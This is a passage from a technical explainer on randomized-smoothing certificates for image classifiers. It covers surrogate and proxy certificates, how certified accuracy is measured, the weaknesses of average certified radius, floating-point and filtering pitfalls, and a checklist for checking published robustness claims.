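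The method's guarantee does not hold even for the classifier defined by its own approximation. The radius formula applies to a single function evaluated on noisy copies of each input, but this method makes a new linear approximation around every image, so the original and the attacked image would have different functions. The guarantee is stated for each input, but it holds neither for each input nor on average. The method could provide a fast first guess, which direct sampling would then check.

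### A surrogate network with a calibrated offset

Park and colleagues train a second network, the *surrogate*, to predict the result of the vote from the clean image alone. They first run the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and record the share of votes for each label. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier, and they train only its final layer to reproduce those shares.

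The surrogate's predictions can be wrong, so Park and colleagues measure by how much. On a separate set of images, they subtract a Clopper-Pearson lower bound, computed from real noisy copies, from the surrogate's top probability. They then choose an offset δ that is at least as large as this difference for nearly all of the images. For a new image with a top predicted probability of q, the reported radius is

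σΦ⁻¹(q − δ).

This method applies *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that use past errors to set a margin for future ones. The only major assumption is that the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images. The lower bound is then correct with probability at least 1 − β − γ, where β is the failure probability of the Clopper-Pearson bounds and γ is the share of images for which the offset may be too small.

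With one pass per image instead of 10,000, certified accuracy at radius 0 was almost unchanged:

| Dataset | Direct sampling | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.8% | 33.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 28.0% | 27.4% |

Preparing the surrogate for CIFAR-10 includes recording votes for 50,000 training images. This takes 500 million passes, as many as certifying 50,000 new images directly. The surrogate saves computation only after about 50,000 to 100,000 queries, or roughly 200,000 compared with a method that already samples adaptively.

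The results in the table allow a total failure probability of 25%, instead of the usual 0.1%. Park and colleagues allowed the same 25% for direct sampling, but it makes little difference there. For a label with 90% of 10,000 votes at σ = 0.25, tightening the failure probability from 25% to 0.1% lowers the radius only from 0.317 to 0.307. The surrogate's offset has to cover its prediction errors, and adding noisy copies at calibration would not remove those errors.

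The 25% is also an average over images. At the same setting, CERTIFY would give every image at least a 75% chance of a correct bound, whereas the surrogate's bound could be wrong every time for one image in four and right for the rest. On Tiny ImageNet, those failures could include most of the 27.4% of images that count towards certified accuracy. Failures could also be concentrated in one class, such as stop signs. The guarantee allows either pattern, though nothing suggests that either occurred.

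A more serious problem is that the certificate covers g, but the deployed system returns the surrogate's label, which an attack inside the certified radius can still change. Calibration does not prevent this, because an image chosen to fool the surrogate does not come from the same distribution as the calibration images. The method can estimate how robust g is on ordinary inputs, but a system under attack would still have to use PREDICT to label its inputs.

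### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, also replace the guarantee for each input with an average, but their average accounts for attacks. Their *proxy* is a quick test that approves or rejects an image at a radius r fixed in advance. It adds noise to the image once, runs the network, and approves the image if the score for the predicted label exceeds a threshold.

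A *false approval* occurs when an attacker has changed the label and the proxy approves the image anyway. The aim is to keep the average probability of this below some α, here 5%, for any attack of size up to r. The proof has two parts. First, if an attack can change the label of a clean image, a sound certificate must have rejected that image. False approvals can therefore come only from images that CERTIFY would reject. Second, an attacker can raise the proxy's chance of approval only so far, because the proxy also sees a noisy copy. An average approval rate of a on clean images can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + r/σ), the same function that gave the best risk bound for the single-draw classifier. To keep the rate under attack below α, the rate on clean images must stay below

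Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

To set the threshold, Zargarbashi and colleagues run the full certificate once on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. They choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of the images that the certificate rejected. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet for σ = 0.5 and a ResNet-50:

| Radius | Permitted rate on clean images | Direct sampling, 2,000 copies | Proxy |
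|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 47.6% | 28.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | 41.1% | – |

The entry is missing because 500 calibration images are too few. To be safe, the rule counts one extra false approval, so the measured rate can never be below 1/501, or about 0.2%. Reaching 0.08% would take about 1,200 images.

A calibration that uses more computation does better at large radii. It uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image to estimate the proxy's chance of approving that image, then works out the worst attack for each image separately. With a vision transformer, this raised the share of images approved at radius 0.5 from 37.5% to 49.8% and made radius 0.75 feasible. Direct sampling certified 68.4% at radius 0.5. The calibration uses one set of noisy copies to choose the threshold and a fresh set to check it, for the same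 reason that CERTIFY needs new copies after guessing the label.

The certification decision takes one pass instead of 1,950, but the system still needs a label. Zargarbashi and colleagues get it from a vote over 50 noisy copies, for a total of 51 passes instead of 2,000, or about 39 times fewer. This vote leaves a small gap in the guarantee. The proof assumes the label is the one g returns, but an attack inside the certified radius can leave the leading label's probability barely above 1/2, and a vote over 50 copies may then return the wrong label almost half the time. In a stricter version, the full certificate would require a lead large enough for 50 copies to detect.

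As with the surrogate, the 5% is an average over images, noise and calibration sets, and the rate can be higher for a particular class or calibration set. In one run at radius 0 it was 5.8%. The 5% is also a share of all images, not just approved ones, so if the proxy approves 29% of images, as it did at radius 0.5, the guarantee would allow up to one approval in six to be false. The measured rate of false approvals there was only 0.26% of all images. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses that can tolerate such errors, including monitoring and audits of large datasets. Someone who must rely on the answer for a particular image needs CERTIFY or a valid sequential version of it.

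The proxy can also act as a filter, with the full certificate run only on the images the proxy rejects. At radius 0.14, this took 829 passes per image instead of 2,000. The combined system approved 72.35% of the images, compared with 70.06% for the full certificate alone. The additional 2.29% are images that the proxy approved and the full certificate would have rejected. A combined system should record which of the two approved each image, because only the full certificate's approvals hold for individual images.

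## Measuring certified accuracy and checking a claim

CERTIFY returns a label and a radius for one image, or abstains. To measure a classifier, an evaluator runs it on a labelled test set and counts the images whose label is correct and whose radius is large enough. Suppose ten photographs of traffic signs give these results at σ = 0.5, with 100,000 noisy copies each:

| Image | True label | Returned label | Radius |
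|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | stop | 1.91 |
| 2 | yield | yield | 1.20 |
| 3 | stop | yield | 0.95 |
| 4 | speed limit | speed limit | 0.85 |
| 5 | yield | yield | 0.63 |
| 6 | stop | stop | 0.52 |
| 7 | speed limit | speed limit | 0.41 |
| 8 | yield | stop | 0.30 |
| 9 | stop | stop | 0.12 |
| 10 | speed limit | abstained | – |

At radius 0.5, images 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 count, so certified accuracy is 50%. Image 3 doesn't count because it has the wrong label, even though its radius is large enough. At radius 0, images 7 and 9 also count, so certified accuracy is 70%. At radius 1.0, only images 1 and 2 count, so it is 20%.

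All ten images stay in the denominator. Leaving out image 10 because the program abstained on it would raise the result at radius 0.5 to 56%. Counting every image with a radius of at least 0.5, right or wrong, would give the *certified ratio*, which is 60% here and requires no labels. In an ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues at radius 0.14, the certified ratio was 70.1% and certified accuracy was 56.1%, so one in five certificates was for a wrong label.

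Certified accuracy at radius 0 can be slightly below clean accuracy because CERTIFY, unlike PREDICT, requires a majority. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues report 67% for CERTIFY and 69% for PREDICT with 10,000 copies.

### Why the curve falls and then stops

Certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows, because an image that qualifies at one radius also qualifies at every smaller one. For the ten photographs, the curve drops by 10 points at each correct image's radius and reaches zero just past 1.91. With thousands of images it falls smoothly at first and then drops abruptly, as in these CIFAR-10 results from Cohen and colleagues:

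| σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |
| Best of the four | 83% | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

The curve for σ = 0.25 ends at 0.95 because the number of copies sampled per image limits the radius that can be certified, not because attacks are known to succeed beyond 0.95. With a million copies per image, the same classifier's curve would end at about 1.09.

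No single classifier has all the accuracies in the last row. To get 83% clean accuracy, a user has to deploy the classifier with σ = 0.12, which gives no certificates at radius 0.5. Getting 14% certified accuracy at radius 1.5 means accepting a clean accuracy of 47%.

### False certificates and small test sets

A published certified accuracy has two sources of statistical error. The first is the random noise. CERTIFY gives an image a false certificate with probability at most α, so the expected number of false certificates among N test images is at most αN, which is 10 for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at α = 0.001.

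Cohen and colleagues therefore call the measured share *approximate* certified accuracy, and they prove a correction. Call an image bad if g mislabels it or if its label is not stable out to radius r. Each bad image enters the count with probability at most α, and Bernstein's inequality limits how far the number of such errors can exceed its mean. Subtracting that limit from the measured share a gives a lower bound that holds with probability at least 1 − ρ:

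true certified accuracy ≥ [a − α − √(2α(1 − α) · log(1/ρ)/N) − log(1/ρ)/(3N)] / (1 − α).

For a = 0.49, N = 500 and α = ρ = 0.001, the bound is 48.0%. With 10,000 images, the correction shrinks to about 0.2 percentage points. For the 500-image sample, an exact binomial calculation gives a slightly higher bound of 48.2%. The chance of five or more false certificates among 500 images is below one in a thousand, so at least 241 of the 245 certificates are sound with 99.9% confidence.

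Choosing the test images introduces the second error. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, and a share of 49% among 500 has a standard error of

√(0.49 · 0.51/500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points.

Another random 500 images could easily have given a certified accuracy of 46% or 52%. The only way to reduce this error is to test more images, since neither more noisy copies nor a smaller α would reduce it.

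One calculation can cover both errors if the images are a random sample and each gets fresh noise. The number of certified images then follows a binomial distribution whose success probability exceeds the true certified accuracy by at most α. If 245 out of 500 images are certified, the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson lower bound, minus 0.1 percentage points for α, is about 45%.

A comparison between two methods can be more precise than their separate errors suggest if both were tested on the same images. Suppose one method certifies 49% of 500 images and the other certifies 52%. If the samples were independent, the 3-point difference would have a standard error of 3.2 points. But if the first method alone certifies 10 of the images and the second alone certifies 25, only those 35 images affect the difference, and the standard error falls to 1.2 points. Readers can calculate this smaller error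 only if the researchers publish the results for each image.

### Average certified radius

Many papers condense the certified accuracy curve into one score, the *average certified radius*. This is the mean radius over the test set, counting wrong answers and abstentions as zero, and it equals the area under the curve. For the ten photographs it is 0.564, and a third of that comes from Image 1.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should abandon this score. They begin with a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same label. On a test set with two equally common classes, it is right half the time, and every vote is unanimous. Its average certified radius is therefore half of the largest radius that the sample size allows, which grows without limit as the number of copies increases.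 They compare it with a classifier that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly, so that its majority vote is always right. At σ = 1 the scores are:

| Noisy copies | Constant label | 90% correct on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of copies increases. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead. At the usual 100,000, it scores 1.91 and the other classifier scores 1.26, although the constant classifier is no more accurate than a coin toss on clean images.

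This follows from the formula for the radius. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to an image's certified radius, as much as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76. The slope of the radius with respect to p_A is about 2.5σ at p_A = 0.5, although the paper describes it as close to zero there, and exceeds 1,000σ near the sampling ceiling. While p_A stays below 0.5, the image contributes nothing, even if a better network raises p_A.

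A training method can thus raise its score by working on images that are already easy. Sun and colleagues found signs of this in published methods by measuring how strongly images influence the network's weights during training. With ordinary Gaussian augmentation, an average easy image, with p_A above 0.5, had 0.45 times as much influence as an average hard one. With CAT-RS, a 2023 method with the best previous score, the ratio was 4.28.

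They then built a method to exploit the score deliberately. It starts with Gaussian augmentation and, after a warm-up period, makes three changes:

1. It discards the training images with low p_A.
2. It shows the network images with a large estimated radius more often.
3. It searches for noise of the usual length that makes the network err on an image it otherwise labels correctly, and trains on that noise.

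The result had the highest average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels. At σ = 0.5 the figures were:

| Training | Average radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Easy images favoured | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

On ImageNet the method reproduced 85% to 97% of the improvement in score that the best earlier methods had made over Gaussian augmentation.

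The experiment shows that a method can lead on this score while clean accuracy falls by 9 points, but it does not show that the gains are illusory. Someone whose threat model extends to radius 1.0 should prefer the last row to the first, and Sun and colleagues agree that the field has made progress. The lost accuracy also has causes other than the neglect of hard images. At σ = 0.25, discarding those images without making the other two changes left clean accuracy at 81.2%, compared with 81.3% for Gaussian augmentation, and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.0% to 53.7%. The search for difficult noise, used alone, lowered clean accuracy to 76.7%.

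A survey of 13 conference papers from 2020 to 2024 found that ten customized the network and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on average certified radius without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

Sun and colleagues recommend two replacements. When the number of copies and α are fixed, researchers should report the best certified accuracy over several σ at each radius. This compares training methods fairly for someone who has already chosen a radius, but someone buying a classifier also needs that classifier's full curve. When the number of copies varies, researchers should report the distribution of p_A over the test images, estimated from a large sample. For the same σ, one network is better than another at any sampling budget if it has a larger share of images above every value of p_A from 0.5 to 1. If the two distributions cross, the better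 network depends on the radius.

### Rounding errors

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds the sum of a pixel value and its noise, and the rounding depends on the original pixel value. The noisy copies of two nearby images should overlap heavily, but after rounding they may have few exact values in common. A base classifier that reacted to the last digits could tell the two images apart, and its votes on one would carry almost no information about its votes on the other.

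Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show that floating-point arithmetic can produce false certificates. One classifier they built received a certified radius of 1.26 around an input, although the predicted label changes at a distance of about 0.8. They also prove that a classifier exists that would appear to have 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images sorted into two classes, although every image has an adversarial example within distance 1. Since these classifiers are constructed deliberately, the main danger is that a dishonest vendor could pass an audit on a known test set.

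Their remedy never adds noise to a stored number:

1. Allow only a fixed grid of noisy pixel values, such as the 255 brightness steps continued well below black and above white.
2. Calculate with high-precision arithmetic how likely Gaussian noise is to land nearest to each grid value.
3. Draw grid values with those probabilities, using uniformly random whole numbers.

Mathematically, this is ordinary Gaussian noise followed by rounding. The rounding counts as the first step of the base classifier, so the usual radius applies. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the sound procedure and the standard one gave certified accuracies within 0.4 percentage points of each other at every radius and noise level, so there is no sign that rounding has distorted results for ordinary networks.

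The sound procedure took 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and the standard one took 9.82, but the sound procedure was this fast only because it drew the noise once and reused it for every image. With fresh noise for each image, it took 31.70 seconds. When noise is reused, each certificate is still valid for a test image chosen without knowledge of the noise, and the expected number of false certificates is still at most αN. But the errors are no longer independent, so many could occur together, and the correction for approximate certified accuracy no longer holds. A deployed system should not reuse noise, because an attacker who learned it could search for images on which the sampled vote is misleading.

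### Differences between the proof and the program

A sound certificate for g does not apply to a system that runs f once on the clean image, or that votes with a different σ. Preprocessing can cause less visible mistakes. Many ImageNet programs divide pixel values by about 0.225 before passing them to the network. If a program adds noise of σ = 0.5 after this division, the noise level on the 0–1 scale is 0.11, and quoting the radius without converting it to that scale overstates the guarantee more than fourfold.

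Resizing matters for the same reason. Suppose a program enlarges a 32 by 32 image to 224 by 224 by repeating each pixel 49 times, and then adds noise. A perturbation of the small image becomes seven times as long in ℓ2 norm, so a radius of 1.0 on the large image corresponds to a radius of only about 0.14 on the small one. Steps applied after the noise that use only the noisy copy, such as clipping or denoising, don't change the radius formula.

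The votes must also be independent. Voráček and Hein point out that a base classifier whose output depends on earlier calls can receive false certificates. A network that normalizes each image with statistics from its whole batch also breaks this condition, because the label of one noisy copy depends on the others.

### Discarding noisy copies before the vote

Some systems discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure and count only the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) explain in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* why the usual radius formula then fails. Suppose a filter keeps one copy in ten, and 90% of the kept copies get the label "stop sign". The radius formula limits how fast the probability of a fixed event can change as the image moves. "Kept and labelled stop sign" is such an event, but its probability is only 0.09. The 0.90 is that probability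 divided by the share of copies the filter keeps, which an attack can also change.

The simplest counterexample has a single pixel and σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy values below −1, which the network labels 0, and values above 1, which it labels 1. At the input −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the votes left after filtering, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. By symmetry, however, the majority label changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

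The remedy is to keep the discarded copies in the denominator. Let s_A be the probability that a copy survives and gets the leading label, and s_B the same for the runner-up. Dividing both by the survival rate does not change which is larger, so the filtered vote has the same winner, and the valid radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B)).

In the one-pixel example, this gives exactly 0.1. With s_A = 0.09 and s_B = 0.01, it gives 0.49σ, whereas the invalid calculation would give 1.28σ. The program must count the runner-up separately because s_A can be far below 1/2. This count needs no further passes through the network.

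Khilji and colleagues tested the difference on the published image code of AuditVotes, a certified defence that keeps only copies with a softmax score above 0.9. They used σ = 0.25 and two test sets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar images. At radius 0.5 the results were:

| Calculation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of surviving copies (invalid) | 60.1% | 44.1% |
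| Share of all copies | 32.0% | 17.5% |
| No filter | 39.2% | 24.0% |

Nearly half of the apparent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was unproven, and the provable result was worse with the filter than without it. Some of the invalid certificates were also false. Among 128 images chosen without looking at the model's output, the researchers found 12 whose label changed inside the claimed radius, and they confirmed each change with fresh samples. A more thorough search might have found more.

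The usual formula is still valid when the filter keeps a *convex* set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. For example, a filter might keep only the copies whose average brightness lies in a given range. A confidence filter does not qualify, because it normally keeps separate regions for separate labels. For some other filters, a proven limit on how widely the surviving copies spread allows a certificate based on the Rényi divergence. With one such filter, this method certified 892 of 2,000 images at radius 0.2, compared with 725 for the joint probabilities and 948 for smoothing without a filter.

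### Does certification make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds for an attacker who stays within the norm limit, but they argue that real attackers may exceed it. They add that the test sets in research papers may not resemble the data a system will meet, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for choosing between certification schemes. Users who hear that robustness is "guaranteed" may take risks that the theorem does not cover.

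The best reply is to certify the received image and abstain unless its certified radius exceeds the attacker's limit r. An attack within the threat model then cannot have changed any label the classifier returns. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe this as the standard use of a certificate. It relies on the distance from the original image to the received one being the same as the distance back. If an attacker inserts words into a text, the certificate must instead cover deleting words from the received text, because deleting the inserted words restores the original.

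Acting only on certified labels reduces the share of images guaranteed a correct answer under attack, and published curves do not show this loss directly. Moving an image by r can reduce its certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), by up to r, so the original needs a radius above 2r to guarantee that the attacked image still has one above r. With Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25, a system that always returns g's label is provably right on 49% of images for attacks up to 0.5. For a system that acts only on certified labels, the guaranteed share is the certified accuracy at radius 1.0, which is zero at that noise level and 37% at σ = 0.5. This system will abstain on many of the other images, so an attacker can still block answers, and someone has to handle those cases.

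*MRCert* (2026) studies attacks that use a visible patch and reports certificates separately for clean and attacked inputs. One competing method certified more clean images than MRCert but could not certify attacked ones.

Certifying received images does not answer the objections about unrealistic limits and test sets. A company that advertises security based on certified accuracy has to show separately that its attackers are limited to small ℓ2 perturbations, which is true of few real attackers.

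### A checklist for published claims

1. Confirm that the figure belongs to the classifier in use, with the same σ, preprocessing and voting rule.
2. Convert the radius to the 0–1 pixel scale and check which norm it uses.
3. Calculate the ceiling σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). If CERTIFY produced the results, a positive certified accuracy beyond it is a mistake.
4. Look for the curve at each σ. A row of best results may combine several classifiers.
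5. Calculate the standard error from the number of test images before believing a lead of a few points.
6. Check whether α applies to each image or only on average.
7. Make sure that abstentions stay in the denominator of certified accuracy, and discarded noisy copies in the denominator of the vote.
8. If the system will act only on certified labels, read the curve at twice the attacker's limit.
9. Attack the certified images inside their radii. If more labels change than α can explain, the code or one of its assumptions is wrong.
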